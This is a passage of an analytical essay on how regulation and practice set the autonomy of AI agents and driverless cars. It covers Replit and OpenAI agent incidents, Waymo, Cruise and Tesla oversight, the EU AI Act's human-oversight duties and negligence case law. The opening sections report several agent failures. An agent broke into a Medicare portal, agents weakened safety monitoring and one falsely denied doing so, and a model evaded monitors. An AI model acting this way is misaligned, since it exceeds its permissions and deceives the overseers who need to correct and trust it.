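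Replit responded to the deletion by restricting what its agent could access. In September 2025, two months after the accident, it released a new version that could work by itself for up to 200 minutes, and advertised this as a large increase in autonomy. The public failure did not lead Replit to bring back step-by-step approval or make the agent ask more often. Letting the agent work longer within tighter limits may well be safer than asking a tired user to approve every command.

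### The cases OpenAI published

*Fortune* counted 19 cases of agent misbehavior that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. The case with the largest political effect was in Australia. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that an agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. The break-in happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that three other government systems might have been affected.

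Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the slow disclosure. Officials seem to have been at least as angry about the delay as about the breach, judging by Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that show delays and worries in the Australian government's own response. In November the same magazine reported that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI, which could still lead to a law, a code of practice or little change.

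OpenAI had already changed its internal policy because of a different case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which exposed vulnerabilities in how the company trained and evaluated its own. Afterwards it put strict controls on both. For Astra, a more capable model, it went further:

- Automated monitors check every use of the model with tools inside the company and alert staff who can stop the work.
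- A new model has to pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and even then only a limited group gets it at first.
- OpenAI paused work that did not yet meet these requirements.

OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it called "significant compute cost". It therefore gave up some speed and money, so the changes amount to more than a public apology. But they are recent, and the monitors have known gaps. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers asked it to. According to ABC News, on 20 October the company described two further cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

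None of this slowed the products much. ChatGPT Work came out in July on the same day as the GPT-5.6 system card, which reported that the new model exceeded the user's intent in coding tests more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. Dots followed in September, five days after the Medicare breach made headlines. OpenAI seems to have taken its accidents into account, since dots run on the more heavily monitored model and do their background work with read-only tools. But software does most of the new supervision, with employees on call. Customers have not gone back to watching their agents, and approving a payment would not have prevented the Medicare breach.

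### Why payments still need a person

Companies wrote rules for agents that spend money before those agents were widely used, which is the reverse of what we would expect if practice set the standard. OpenAI wrote its confirmation policy before anyone had used Operator, and Google's partners published rules for purchases without a person present when agents rarely completed any purchase. Companies, rather than governments, set these standards deliberately. Habit has had little chance to shape them because few people have yet let an agent buy anything in their absence.

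Outside payment, autonomy grew in small steps. The agent gained persistent sign-ins, background work and an option to let a model approve websites, and users no longer had to watch it. Most of these changes appeared on a help page that few people read. None of them is alarming alone, but together they let an agent work overnight in a user's accounting software. Users still approve individual steps, but those approvals cover a smaller part of the job. By the time the user sees a total, the agent has already chosen the shop, the product and which alternatives to leave out.

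One explanation for the stubbornness of payment approval is that people consider it wrong for software to spend their money unasked. Another is that banks and card networks bear much of the cost of disputed payments, and they want proof that a customer agreed. The second seems more likely to me than to OpenAI's marketing department,

The Visa agreement supports the second explanation, because it would replace approval of each purchase with spending caps and permitted merchants once the payment system can handle disputes. If approval then disappears quickly, that would show it was never a strong norm.

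There is little evidence that people accept this level of autonomy. OpenAI has published no figures on how many users choose "Auto approve" for websites or would let a dot buy things alone, so there is no evidence comparable to the records for coding agents. Not all press coverage was favorable. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) ran in Engadget with the summary "Sure, seems safe." Albanese's reaction is clearer evidence of a limit, because he treated the break-in as a wrong that called for an explanation. But he was objecting to an agent that entered a system without permission, and someone who shares that objection could still be happy to let an agent pay the electricity bill.

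Carry-over has begun in infrastructure rather than law. In its wallet announcement, OpenAI asks websites to avoid blocking agents by accident, and asks payment and risk systems to recognise legitimate purchases by agents. A shop that complies will have adapted to autonomous buyers before any legislature has considered them. However, Steele notes that several retailers and service providers have banned AI agents from their platforms, so a shop may still refuse to sell to an agent with a valid card and its owner's fingerprint.

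## Driverless cars under two kinds of oversight

A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, so officials can refuse before the public has got used to them. Teslas that steer themselves while their owners supervise need no such permit. Waymo has increased its cars' autonomy through permits, while Tesla has mostly done so through software updates.

### Assisting a driver or replacing one

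SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Software steers or controls the speed at Level 1 and does both at Level 2, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather its maker has defined). A Level 5 car could drive wherever a person could.

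The legal line between driver assistance and autonomy falls between Levels 2 and 3. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the department's proposed rules, reserves the term "autonomous vehicle" for Levels 3 to 5, where the car can operate without a person controlling or monitoring it. A car can therefore count as driver assistance because its maker tells the driver to keep watching, however well it drives. The department proposed allowing itself to use any relevant information to decide how to classify a car.

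American policy on human control once differed sharply between weapons and cars. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared official documents from 2012 to 2018. The Pentagon's directive required human judgment over the use of force, but the Department of Transportation's 2018 framework, AV 3.0, no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver. People feared losing control of weapons, but a main purpose of automating cars was to remove the driver.

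Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as being able to override the machine, from indirect control, which is how far people can trust the system's performance. California let Waymo's cars operate without direct control from the driver's seat in return for evidence about how they perform. Tesla's customers keep direct control, but it does little good if they aren't watching the road.

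AV 3.0 doesn't fit the theory of practice well, because a federal department accepted driverless cars when hardly any existed. But it was guidance rather than binding policy, and some states still required safety drivers. Firlej and Taeihagh also studied what governments wrote and deliberately excluded how people behaved, so their comparison is only a starting point and doesn't test the theory.

### California's permits

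California's legislature allowed testing with a driver in 2012, and the DMV issued the first rules in 2014. Rules for cars with nobody in the driver's seat took effect on 2 April 2018, weeks after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona despite having a safety driver. The DMV rewrote the system in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary car now has to pass through three stages:

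| Permit | What the company may do | What it must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test with a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over | Qualified test drivers and basic safety information |
| Driverless testing | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Offer the technology to the public commercially | A further 50,000 miles without a driver, and a safety case |

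A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe enough. Paid passenger rides also need approval from the state's utilities commission.

Before 2026, companies did not have to graduate from one permit on this ladder to the next, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In 2018 an applicant for driverless testing had to define the car's operational design domain, keep a communication link to the car and give the police a plan for dealing with it. Companies also had to monitor their test vehicles at all times, according to Coren (2018) in *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records a complaint from the American Automobile Association's clubs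 that it was unclear what data or criteria the department used to grant permits.

Waymo received California's first driverless testing permit in October 2018. It covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, by day and night. In September 2021, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced deployment permits for Waymo and its rival Cruise (California DMV, 2021). In November 2025, the department opened the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, but only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing, and only three had received one for driverless deployment.

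People still help these cars remotely, advising them when they are stuck but not driving them. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. A 2024 state law required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, but only from July 2026.

### Losing a permit

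The state could reverse a deployment, as it did with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV then had no formal power short of suspending or revoking a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later gave up the service.

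The April 2026 rules gave the DMV the intermediate powers it had lacked. It can now limit a company's fleet, hours, area or types of road, or require a person in the car. The DMV used these powers against Waymo within seven months.

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. It reported more than a dozen such incursions to the federal safety agency in June, recalled the cars and later resumed the rides. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

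The order applied only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, while its driverless rides continued on ordinary streets. Waymo had therefore gone back to the first stage on freeways. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101.

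### Waymo's crash record

The freeway ban came while Waymo was publishing excellent safety figures. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 841 (82 per cent) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The count includes every such crash involving a Waymo, regardless of fault.

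The result depends on the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier company study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, built its benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. It matched them to the vehicle types, road types and places where Waymo operated, because city streets and country highways have different crash rates. The method still compares Waymo with the average across all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so Waymo's lead over a sober and attentive driver would be smaller.

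Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but an outside study reached a similar one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the study's figure for injury crashes as 81 per cent lower. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but Waymo did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small. The cars also rarely caused the crashes they were in. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, puts their rate of running into the back of another vehicle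 at 91 per cent below that of human drivers.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers in the places studied, but it doesn't address the DMV's complaint, because crash counts leave out a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anyone. Waymo has also described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, which would make them a poor guide to freeways. The DMV acted on a hazard that hadn't yet injured anyone, which the air forces and software companies in the earlier cases seldom did.

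### Tesla's changing demand for attention

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) to private owners as a system they must supervise. It follows a route, steers, changes lanes and parks. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve such a system before it goes on sale. The agency can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk.

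How closely the driver must watch is partly a software setting, and Tesla has changed it repeatedly. Autopilot, a simpler system released in October 2015, measured attention by the slight force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Two later changes required more of drivers. After an update in September 2016, four months after a fatal crash in Florida, drivers who ignored repeated warnings could not use Autopilot again until they parked. In 2021, Tesla also started using a camera inside the car to detect inattention.

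Tesla began to demand less of drivers using FSD. At the end of 2022, a Twitter user suggested dropping the reminders to hold the wheel for people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with the system. *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and promised an update, and that NHTSA looked into it. In mid-2024, version 12.4 began to monitor drivers mainly by camera, so those who kept looking ahead no longer had to keep showing that a hand was on the wheel. In December 2025, Musk said that the newest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, although nearly every American state forbids texting while driving.

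A camera may well measure attention better than a steering wheel does, since someone can hold the wheel while reading a message. The 2024 change could therefore have made supervision less annoying without weakening it. Permission to text is harder to defend this way, because drivers look away from the road to text, and the system is still sold as one that needs constant supervision.

NHTSA obtained real changes, but they came late. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could break traffic rules, for instance at junctions. In December 2023, after an investigation of more than two years, it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis but added more prominent alerts and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Both recalls were software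 updates. In April 2024, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the December recall had worked, noting that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. Tesla released the looser version of FSD soon afterwards.

Later investigations have focused on how the cars drive. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars with FSD. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted Xinhua report, says NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of cars running red lights or breaking other traffic laws, including 14 crashes that had injured 23 people. These cases also concern driver attention, because a system that runs red lights needs an alert driver.

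In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress asked NHTSA to deal with misuse of both systems (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). He also questioned whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all (Popa, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, 2026). The 43 videos suggest that the monitoring doesn't reliably prevent drivers from sleeping, though they can't show how common sleeping is among millions of drivers.

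Waymo had the same problem with a professional safety driver in June 2018, when, Coren reports, one of its minivans crashed after the driver fell asleep and accidentally switched off the self-driving software. Patriot crews had a similar job on long, quiet watches. Waymo eventually removed the person from the car, which required a permit. Tesla has kept the driver but changed what it asks them to do.

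Tesla now also runs its own robotaxis. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA was reviewing a petition about them in October and estimated the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

### Did the permits set the level?

Part of the California system formalized what companies had already done. Waymo began driverless testing in Phoenix in 2017, a year before California let it do the same. The DMV based its 50,000-mile threshold on testing data from manufacturers it had already approved, and its 500,000-mile threshold for heavy lorries on the distances fleets had covered in other jurisdictions. The new power to shrink a fleet lets regulators order the kind of reduction that Cruise had accepted voluntarily.

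Meeting the threshold also proves little about safety by itself. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes (841 ÷ 0.82) in about 271 million miles, or one every 264,000 miles. A car no safer than the average driver would therefore have roughly a five-in-six chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a safety driver would improve the odds further. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case, and the DMV says it will judge each application as a whole rather than rely on mileage alone.

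But the permits did limit what companies could do. Waymo drove without anyone at the wheel in Arizona, which required no comparable permit, while it still needed a safety driver in California. Its technology was much the same in both states, so the difference in autonomy suggests that the rules mattered. Cruise lost its driverless service after an official decision. The freeway ban put people back behind the wheel, although Waymo's overall record was better than that of human drivers. The companies supplied much of the standard for what counted as good evidence, but the state decided whether and where they could act on that evidence.

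The comparison with Tesla is less clear because the two companies use different sensors, and one runs a fleet while the other sells cars to private owners. The permits therefore can't explain every difference between them. Requiring a permit for each change in FSD's attention rules might also have delayed safety improvements, but it would have forced Tesla to defend the 2024 change with evidence before millions of people could use it. European regulators did approve FSD in advance, though Popa notes that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the regulators were.

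### Waymo and Tesla under the four tests

The order of events in Waymo's California deployment counts against the theory, because the state required permits from the beginning and the company waited for them. Tesla's case fits much better, since the company first decided how attentive an FSD driver had to be and investigators then responded. However, traffic laws already required drivers to control their cars and not to text, so Tesla's updates were weakening an existing standard rather than creating a new one.

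Waymo and Tesla both moved in small steps. Each of Waymo's major steps had a date, an official decision and usually a news report, and the public could object. San Francisco's transport authority objected in January 2023, citing emergency calls about stalled and erratic cars, but the utilities commission approved the expansion that August. Tesla made its changes through software releases that owners installed at home, and some outsiders learned of them only from Musk's posts. Gradual change can evidently happen with or without public decisions, but only Tesla's version resembles the process that Bode and Huelss describe.

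Public acceptance of driverless cars is weaker than the number of rides suggests. Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California by September 2025. But a University of California, Berkeley survey cited in the Assembly paper found that only 51 per cent of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists trusted driverless cars, compared with 72.5 per cent of passengers. The passengers had chosen to ride, so they may have trusted the cars beforehand. In a national poll commissioned by a road-safety group in 2026, 81 per cent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 per cent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. A permit may help make the cars acceptable to these people.

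Tesla's case offers even less evidence of approval. The driver who asked for fewer reminders evidently thought his experience entitled him to less supervision, much as experienced users of coding agents turn off the prompts. But a sleeping driver shows only that the car allows it, and the congressman treated sleeping drivers as a danger to be stopped.

Earlier deployments clearly shaped later rules in California, where the mileage of earlier applicants became the minimum for later ones. The state took its standard of evidence from those companies, but it could still remove a company from the freeway. There is less sign that Tesla's practice shaped American rules. In its 2023 recall, NHTSA asked for more driver attention than Tesla had been demanding, and in 2026 a member of Congress was still asking the agency to enforce the recall.

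## Laws that take their meaning from practice

California's permit rules set the number of miles a company must drive before it can remove the driver. Many laws instead require oversight to be "effective", control to be "appropriate" or care to be "reasonable", because legislators can't foresee every machine. An inspector, a judge or a company lawyer later has to decide what the word means, and the easiest way is to look at what similar organisations already do. Practice can therefore set the level of autonomy even where the law came first, as may happen with the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The European Union's AI Act relies on several such words.

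### What Article 14 requires

The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, exempts military systems and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products. The others are used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that fixes software bugs or buys shoes would normally fall outside these fields, but it would fall inside them if an employer used it to rank job applicants.

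The duty to make human oversight possible rests first on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider builds some of the measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, and may leave others for the customer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

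- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The customer, which the Act calls the deployer, must then choose those people. *Article 26* in the European Commission's text requires that they have competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, but may organise the oversight as it likes.

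For a recruitment system, the provider might build a screen that explains why an applicant was ranked fortieth, a way to move her up the list and a control that stops the ranking. The employer would assign someone to oversee the system who understands the ranking and has the authority to overrule it. Neither article limits how many applicants that person may review in an hour, so a recruiter with 20 seconds for each could have the necessary tools, knowledge and authority but too little time to use them.

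Article 14 requires approval before action only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For all other high-risk systems, supervision may be enough.

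Oversight must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which most naturally means that a system that does more by itself needs stronger oversight. The article sets no maximum level of autonomy, so the provider chooses the level and then fits the oversight to it. A provider could even argue that approving each step suits a slow system but not one that takes a thousand actions an hour, so high autonomy justifies less human involvement. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate", which applies to the five abilities, gives this argument some support. An inspector could answer that the oversight must still be effective, and that nobody can effectively oversee a thousand actions an hour.

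### Standards and the state of the art

The word "effectively" is too vague for an engineer to build to, so the Act relies on technical standards to specify what it requires. The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the EU publishes such a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its system meets the requirement.

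Whoever writes the standard on oversight will therefore largely decide how much a person has to do. Many of the experts work at the companies that build these systems, and an engineer asked to define adequate oversight will probably start from designs that already work commercially. This would count as carry-over under the fourth test, though a drafting committee can reject what companies do.

The other link to practice is in Article 8 of the European Commission's text, which makes providers meet the requirements "taking into account" the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If specialists agree that a certain display helps people catch errors, but most companies don't install it until years later, this phrase would make the law stricter than common practice. But if specialists come to agree that a second AI model reviews an agent's actions better than a tired employee does, a provider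 could cite the same phrase in favour of removing the employee.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard on high-risk systems appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. The others, including any on human oversight, are still in development.

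How to test for compliance is also unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice of test could matter more than the wording of the law. A system with a stop button and a named supervisor would pass a checklist even if the supervisor missed every mistake, but an experiment would expose the problem.

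Meanwhile, companies are filling the gap themselves. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked about human oversight point to an organisational chart "and assume that is enough". Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers a better model in its *Human oversight guideline*, which works through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. Another comes from the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, who suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* taking cues from data protection law, which already requires "meaningful" human involvement in some automated decisions.

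### Sixteen more months

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The legislators cited the missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

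The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to whether the standards and other support were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the standards are late again, the duties will begin without them, and companies will have even more reason to look at what their competitors do. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels mostly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay.

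Until December 2027, an AI agent may screen job applicants or assess borrowers in the EU without its provider having to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's bans still apply, as do data protection and discrimination laws.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. The amending law confirms that if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to a new customer in 2029, and Article 14 would not require its provider to make human oversight possible. Like the Pentagon's exemption for older air defences, this writes existing practice into the rule. But the stated aim was to give providers time, and the text does not treat the old level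 of oversight as adequate.

How long an agent stays exempt depends largely on what counts as a significant change. Providers update their agents every few weeks, so few may stay exempt for long. But a provider who wants to keep the exemption has a reason to add autonomy in steps too small to count as significant. An authority could stop this by assessing the steps together, if it noticed them.

The same law loosened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies using AI had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. The legislators cited "experience shared by stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. This is a fairly clear case of legislators relaxing a rule to suit what organisations found convenient, and it matters for oversight because a supervisor who doesn't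 understand a system can't use a stop button well. Article 14 still requires that overseers be able to understand high-risk systems, so the change affects other systems most.

### A score that was already a decision

An older European rule on automation, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

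The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited this workaround in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

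In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this division of labour. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges held that where a bank draws "strongly" on the score, the score is itself a fully automated decision, whatever happens at the bank afterwards. They worried that a narrower reading would let companies get round Article 22. It would also have left OQ with nobody to question, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing. The judges left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

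Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The court therefore used practice to interpret an open-ended word, but with the opposite result from the one Bode and Huelss would expect. Lenders' habit of following the score brought it under a prohibition rather than making the habit acceptable. A bank that really weighed other evidence would have been in a stronger position than one that followed the score as other banks did.

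The ruling has limits. The judges accepted the German court's description of how banks behave without measuring it, and another court might find that lenders rely on a score less. The judges also stressed that three parties were involved. If an employer's own recruiter approves the rankings of the employer's own software, one company has all the information, and that part of the reasoning no longer applies. The worry about circumvention would remain, because an officer who approves nearly everything the software proposes is hard to distinguish from a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score.

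Article 22 itself may change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission has proposed turning it from a right into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An official opinion on the proposal objected to giving up the prohibition in principle. Member states also seem to have been reluctant. A compromise text circulating in the Council early in 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments settled their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until those end, the existing text still applies, as interpreted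 in the 2023 ruling.

### Tugs without radios

Negligence law has dealt with the same problem for much longer. A person who causes harm must usually pay if she failed to take reasonable care, and a natural defense is that she did what everyone in her trade does. The best-known American case on this defense involved two tugs that left Norfolk, Virginia, in March 1928, towing coal barges to New York. A gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast.

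The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast twice a day. Other tugs on the same route received the morning forecast or something like it, and four of them took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* heard neither, because the only radios on board were their own sets, which were not working. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received such a forecast.

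In *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand (1932) held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one towing company supplied them. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that common prudence is never strictly the measure, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. The courts must in the end decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and tugs needed storm warnings because they could hardly manoeuvre in a storm with half a mile of heavy barges behind them.

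Hand's famous passage states a broader principle than he needed to decide the case. He found "no custom at all" on radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, so he had no settled practice to overrule. The trial judge had reached the same result for the opposite reason, that radios were already in wide use (LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*). Strictly speaking, the case was also about whether the vessels were seaworthy. But later judges adopted the broader principle, and Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a citation index, lists American courts relying on the opinion more than seventy years later.

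### A firm that copies its competitors

Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent on auto-approve, and the agent emails a client's payroll file to a stranger. The client sues for negligence. The firm can show that its competitors use the same setting, which counts in its favour under Hand's rule. That may well be enough to defeat the claim, since a judge or jury who knows little about agents will be inclined to trust the industry's usual practice. To win, the client would have to identify a precaution that the firm could have taken at reasonable cost and that would have prevented the loss.

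Step approval is a weaker parallel to the radio than a technical limit is. It takes a lot of time, and the firm could cite Anthropic's experiment with paid testers to argue that an employee would probably have clicked "yes" anyway. The tug owners could not argue that a radio would have made no difference, because their own master's testimony contradicted it. As a technical limit, the firm could have blocked the agent from sending files outside the company, much as Replit cut its agent off from live databases. If even a few competitors had set such a limit, a court could use Hand's reasoning to conclude that they were right and the others "too slack".

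There is probably also no custom to appeal to, since Anthropic and OpenAI start their users at different levels of autonomy. A firm would have trouble describing auto-approve as ordinary care if its own supplier had recommended approving each step.

However, Hand's rule does not favour human control as such. If automatic reviewers turn out to catch far more dangerous actions than people do, the firm that kept its employees clicking through prompts could be the one lagging behind. A court in the United States might also avoid the question, since many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss and leave the client to whatever her contract provides.

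### Who has adopted practice and who has overruled it

Both directions have occurred with automated systems, and so far which one has depended a good deal on who interpreted the rule. Organisations interpreting their own duties have tended to read them as requiring what they already do. By Hawley's account, American air defence commanders read the legally required "affirmative human decision" this way, and companies now offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight.

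Courts and regulators with the power to reject an industry's practice have, more often than not, asked for more than the industry was already doing. The Court of Justice did so with credit scores, and American regulators did so with the 2023 Autopilot recall. These few cases are not a fair sample, because a regulator who quietly accepts an industry's practice leaves no ruling to find.

The EU's legislators postponed the oversight duties and softened the literacy duty, largely because companies and standards bodies were not ready. From 2 December 2026, the same law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, and legislators gave the "widespread use" of such systems as a reason for acting. The ban does not concern autonomy, but it shows that a practice can become common enough to provoke a prohibition. Providers also cannot comply just by matching their competitors,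 because their safeguards must both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

Nobody has yet enforced Article 14, so the claim that practice will determine what "effectively" means is still a prediction. By the time the duty begins for recruitment and credit systems, companies will have had an extra sixteen months to form habits. If an authority then accepts the organisational chart as evidence of oversight, it will have adopted those habits. It could instead ask for the logs and check how long reviewers took and how often they disagreed with the machine, if the system records this.

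## Do people come to accept what is common?

When the EU's oversight duties begin in December 2027, inspectors may find that light supervision of AI systems is already common, but they could not conclude from this that people think it is right. Developers who use coding agents and American voters asked about drone strikes mostly approved of practices that were already widespread, but in both groups the approval may have come first. To test whether people approve of a practice because it is common, researchers have to tell a randomly chosen group that it is common and tell another group that it is rare. Psychologists have run many such experiments, but hardly any about AI.

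### What people mean by "normal"

People often defend a practice by calling it normal, which can mean that it is usual or that it is all right. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), found that the word combines both meanings. They asked 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal and a third said what was normal. For television, the estimated average was 4 hours, the ideal 2.3 and the normal amount 3. The normal figure fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities, and the average had about twice as much influence on it as the ideal.

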